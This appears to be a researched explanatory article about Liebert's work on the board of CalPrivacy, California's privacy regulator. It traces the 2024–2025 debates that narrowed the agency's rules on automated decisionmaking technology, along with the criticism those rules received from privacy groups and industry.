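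- **Algorithmic fairness.** Legislators had shelved a proposal to make companies assess and disclose how automated systems affect decisions about housing, jobs and credit. CalPrivacy's rules on automated decisionmaking technology cover some of the same ground.
- **Children.** New laws dealt with chatbots and social media warnings, but platforms still faced no real financial consequences for harming children.

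Liebert and Harris also answered the claim that regulation slows innovation. They compared AI rules to seat belts, air bags and speed limits, which let people get where they need to go more safely. They argued that innovation needs consumers' trust and that clear rules help build it.

The seat belt comparison counters the broad claim that safety rules ruin an industry, because people kept buying cars. It is weaker evidence that rules encourage innovation, and Liebert and Harris gave no example of a rule that had done so. It also doesn't address the industry's more specific complaint about AB 853, because seat belts were a proven technology by the time governments required them in every new car, while TechNet and its ally were objecting to a mandate for something few devices could yet do.

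Some evidence supports Liebert's argument. In April 2025 the committee's staff found that Nikon and Leica had already built cameras that embed provenance data and that free code was available, but that no smartphone yet offered the feature. The staff expected the bill to give manufacturers a reason to add it. If phone makers do so by 2028, AB 853 will support Liebert's argument better than the seat belt does.

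The October 2025 article appears to be Liebert's latest public statement on AI law.

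## What does Liebert do on the board of California's privacy regulator?

Liebert has one of the five votes on CalPrivacy's board. The board's most contested project in these years has been a set of rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). Liebert voted to begin the formal rulemaking in November 2024, backed large cuts to the draft the following April, and voted for the final rules in July 2025. State law requires the board to hold these debates in public, so its transcripts provide a much larger record of Liebert's own words than exists from the 18 years as chief counsel.

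### The board and its members

The board tells CalPrivacy's staff what to change in a draft regulation, votes on the result and hires the executive director. In spring 2025 it chose Tom Kemp, a technology entrepreneur, by four votes to one, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025).

Under Proposition 24, the governor appoints the chair and one other member. The attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Liebert has held the Senate's seat since April 2024, succeeding Lydia de la Torre, whose three-year term had ended that March, according to IAPP.

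Proposition 24 sets no fixed term for board members. They can serve at most eight years in a row, and whoever appointed them can remove them at any time, so Liebert could stay until 2032 or lose the seat sooner. *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, an article by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, reports that Vinhcent Le, whom it calls the board's most privacy-focused member, was removed in 2025.

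Board members usually have other work. The chair, Jennifer Urban, teaches law at Berkeley, and Alastair Mactaggart founded the advocacy group Californians for Consumer Privacy, according to CalPrivacy. Proposition 24 allows outside jobs but requires members to avoid any "incompatible occupation", paid or unpaid, without listing which occupations are incompatible. It also bars them from taking instructions from anyone else. Liebert was director of CITED for much of their time on the board, while the group took positions on bills about data brokers and AI. Liebert could agree with CITED on a question before the board but could not take instructions from it on how to vote.

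### What the first draft covered

The CCPA requires the agency to give people rights over businesses' use of ADMT, including a right to opt out, but does not define the term. Mactaggart, who led the campaign for Proposition 24, took the language from the European Union's privacy law, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. He left out "solely" because, with it, a company could escape the rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software decided. The board therefore had to decide how much human involvement should exempt a decision from the rules.

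Under the November 2024 draft, an employer that uses software to reject job applicants would have to tell them beforehand, let them opt out, and explain on request how the software produced the decision. The employer would also have to assess the risks to applicants' privacy before using the software.

The draft applied the same duties to some uses that did not involve such important decisions. These uses included monitoring workers or students, tracking people in public places, choosing advertisements based on people's behavior, and training certain kinds of software on their data. The wider package also required annual cybersecurity audits.

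### November 2024: Liebert votes to go ahead

Business groups objected mainly to the cost, which the agency put at $3.5 billion, along with tens of thousands of lost jobs. Lou Mastria of the Digital Advertising Alliance compared the draft to asking a shopkeeper not to make recommendations to customers, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024). His comparison overstated the restriction, since businesses could still have shown personalized advertisements to anyone who did not opt out.

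Other opponents wanted the board to wait for the Legislature to deal with AI. Liebert argued that legislators would deliberate less thoroughly, according to IAPP, which wrongly describes Liebert as a former Senate leader. That view is notable from someone who spent more than two decades on legislative staff, though it fits Liebert's 2002 complaint that term limits left committee chairs time for only a couple of issues.

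Liebert called the risks of ADMT "profound" and gave the example of phoning a company and being unable to reach a human. The draft mostly dealt with more serious matters than this common frustration. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports gave a better example, a hiring tool whose scores depended partly on whether a bookshelf was visible behind the applicant in a video interview.

Mactaggart thought the draft regulated a kind of technology when it should have regulated what businesses did with people's information. He said it would require a risk assessment for regression analysis, a statistical method that spreadsheet programs have offered for decades. He wanted to delete the articles on risk assessments and ADMT.

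Urban replied that the board would learn more from public comment than from guessing at further changes. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions* reports that Liebert agreed and reminded colleagues that "sixty percent of Californians voted for the law". The true figure was about 56%. The board voted 4–1 on November 8 to begin formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart against.

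### April 2025: Liebert backs a narrower draft

When the board returned to the draft on April 4, 2025, it had received comments from 626 people and organizations. About 430 came from a letter-writing campaign supporting the ADMT rules, about 165 from industry, and 13 from civil society groups, according to a transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025).

Mactaggart said the comments had convinced him that the agency would face years of lawsuits. He listed six likely challenges, including claims that the rules went beyond the statute and that the required notices and risk assessments would violate the First Amendment by forcing businesses to speak. He moved to pause the rulemaking while staff reported on the legal risks and on cheaper alternatives.

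Before taking a side, Liebert asked Mactaggart whether the narrower options that staff had already prepared would meet his concerns, and whether his motion would stop the process. Mactaggart wanted a broader review than those options allowed. Liebert then pointed out that Mactaggart had helped write the statute's very brief language and had left out "solely" for good reason. Liebert thought the board's job was to balance the success of California's technology companies with consumer protection as AI spread. Liebert wanted to work through the staff's options first, and the board did so.

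| Issue | Draft of November 2024 | Change the board asked for | Liebert's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Included software that substantially helps a person decide | Leave out decisions with real human involvement | Joined the consensus after hearing Mactaggart |
| "Significant decisions" | Included insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services | Delete all three | Agreed, but wanted employment kept for the time being |
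| Behavioral advertising to a business's own customers | Covered | Remove | Agreed |
| Training software on personal data | Covered if the software was capable of certain uses | Cover it only if the business uses it that way, plans to, or lets others do so | Nodded |
| Risk assessments | Yearly summary of each one to the agency | Yearly form with totals and a signed statement | Raised no objection |

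Liebert was most cautious about employment. Mactaggart wanted to remove work assignments from the rules. He cited a company that had made 660 million of them in California in a year, and said the rules could not treat each one as a significant decision. Liebert asked to keep the employment category "in for now" so that the board could get comments and see examples of how businesses used the software. Employment stayed in the final rules.

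Liebert called the removal of the advertising provision "a really big deal" and said it should show critics that the agency was listening. The provision would have let consumers opt out when a business used its own records of their behavior to choose which advertisements to show them. Consumers kept their existing right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their data for advertising on other sites.

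Liebert also discussed the cost of the cybersecurity audits, which Urban said made up most of the package's cost. She blamed the statute, which requires an audit every year. Liebert called that requirement "a bit rigorous" and suggested asking the Legislature to reconsider it. Mactaggart thought the board could already save small firms a great deal, because the statute also required it to consider a business's size and complexity.

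At the end of the discussion, Liebert praised the "really substantial narrowing" and hoped it would reassure people who thought the project had gone too far. Liebert's emphasis had changed, but the praise did not contradict the November vote, when Liebert had objected to narrowing the draft before the public commented on it. Liebert also paid more attention to the Legislature than before, asking how the new definition compared with pending bills. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, replied that the bills tended to use a broader definition and that a narrower rule would leave legislators room to go further.

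Most commenters supported the draft, so the number of comments does not explain the cuts. Board members gave more weight to detailed objections than to form letters. Jeffrey Worthe, then a board member, said he had received the same email every day for about 60 days and doubted that this was an effective way to raise concerns. Consumer Watchdog blames the cuts on relentless industry opposition and a letter from the governor and some legislators.

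### July 2025: the final rules and their critics

The agency published a revised draft in May, and the board approved a largely unchanged version 5–0 on July 24, with Mactaggart in favor. The rights to notice, an explanation and an opt-out now apply only when ADMT replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, and businesses already using ADMT for these decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements.

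Liebert called the rules "thoughtful" and "balanced", told businesses "we have listened to you", and told privacy advocates that this was "the beginning of the effort". Three months later, in the article with Harris, Liebert was still asking the Legislature to require companies to assess and disclose how automated systems affect people.

Privacy groups thought the board had listened to business too much. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) blamed "intense lobbying from Big Tech companies and others" and called the new definition of ADMT "dangerously underinclusive". Consumer Watchdog feared that companies would put a person in charge in name only and then claim the rules did not apply. TechEquity, a nonprofit, gave the example of the insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and denied more than 300,000.

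The final text requires a human reviewer to know how to interpret the software's output, consider it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim would seem to fall short of this. Detecting such cases is harder, because companies do not have to publish their risk assessments and the state sees them in full only on request. EPIC's complaint that the board had also "hollowed out" the assessments is therefore the more serious one.

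The California Hispanic Chamber of Commerce welcomed the changes, but the trade group TechNet still thought the rules were too broad and said a privacy agency should not regulate AI, according to IAPP. TechNet also doubted the agency's forecast of the benefits, with some reason. The agency now expected the rules to cost businesses $4.8 billion over ten years, down from $10 billion, and to bring $282 billion in benefits, mostly from less crime. In April, Worthe had complained that the estimated effect on the state's economy ranged from a loss of $30 billion to a gain of $280 billion, and asked what such a range could mean.

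The board defended itself by saying that it had to write some rules and could revise them later. Urban had said in November that the statute required the regulations and that the California Chamber of Commerce had already sued the agency over earlier delays. In July, Mactaggart said that nothing was "written in stone" and that the board could revisit anything that proved unworkable.

### Liebert's doubts about opt-outs

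Liebert's most sweeping criticism of privacy law came on May 1, 2025, between those two votes. Kemp had just told the board that a large advertising platform now let its partners identify people by their devices' hardware and software, so blocking cookies no longer gave much protection. Liebert replied that expecting consumers to protect their own data was "clearly not working, never has worked, and is totally unreasonable", and compared the board's efforts to swimming upstream.

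This criticism also applies to the ADMT rules Liebert voted for that July. An opt-out helps only people who read the notice, understand it and act on it. Risk assessments put more of the work on businesses, which is another reason it matters how demanding the assessments are.

Some of CalPrivacy's other projects reduce the effort for consumers. Its deletion platform lets a person send one request to hundreds of data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they may never have dealt with. The board advanced rules for the platform at the same July meeting, according to the National Law Review. The agency also sponsored AB 566, a 2025 bill to require browsers and mobile operating systems to include an opt-out preference signal.

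The problem was on the California Privacy Protection Agency board's agenda again in November 2026. The agenda included a session on the weaknesses of privacy notices and early work on rules for "reducing friction" when people use their rights. The amendments up for discussion also covered section 7221, which contained the ADMT opt-out in the 2025 draft.
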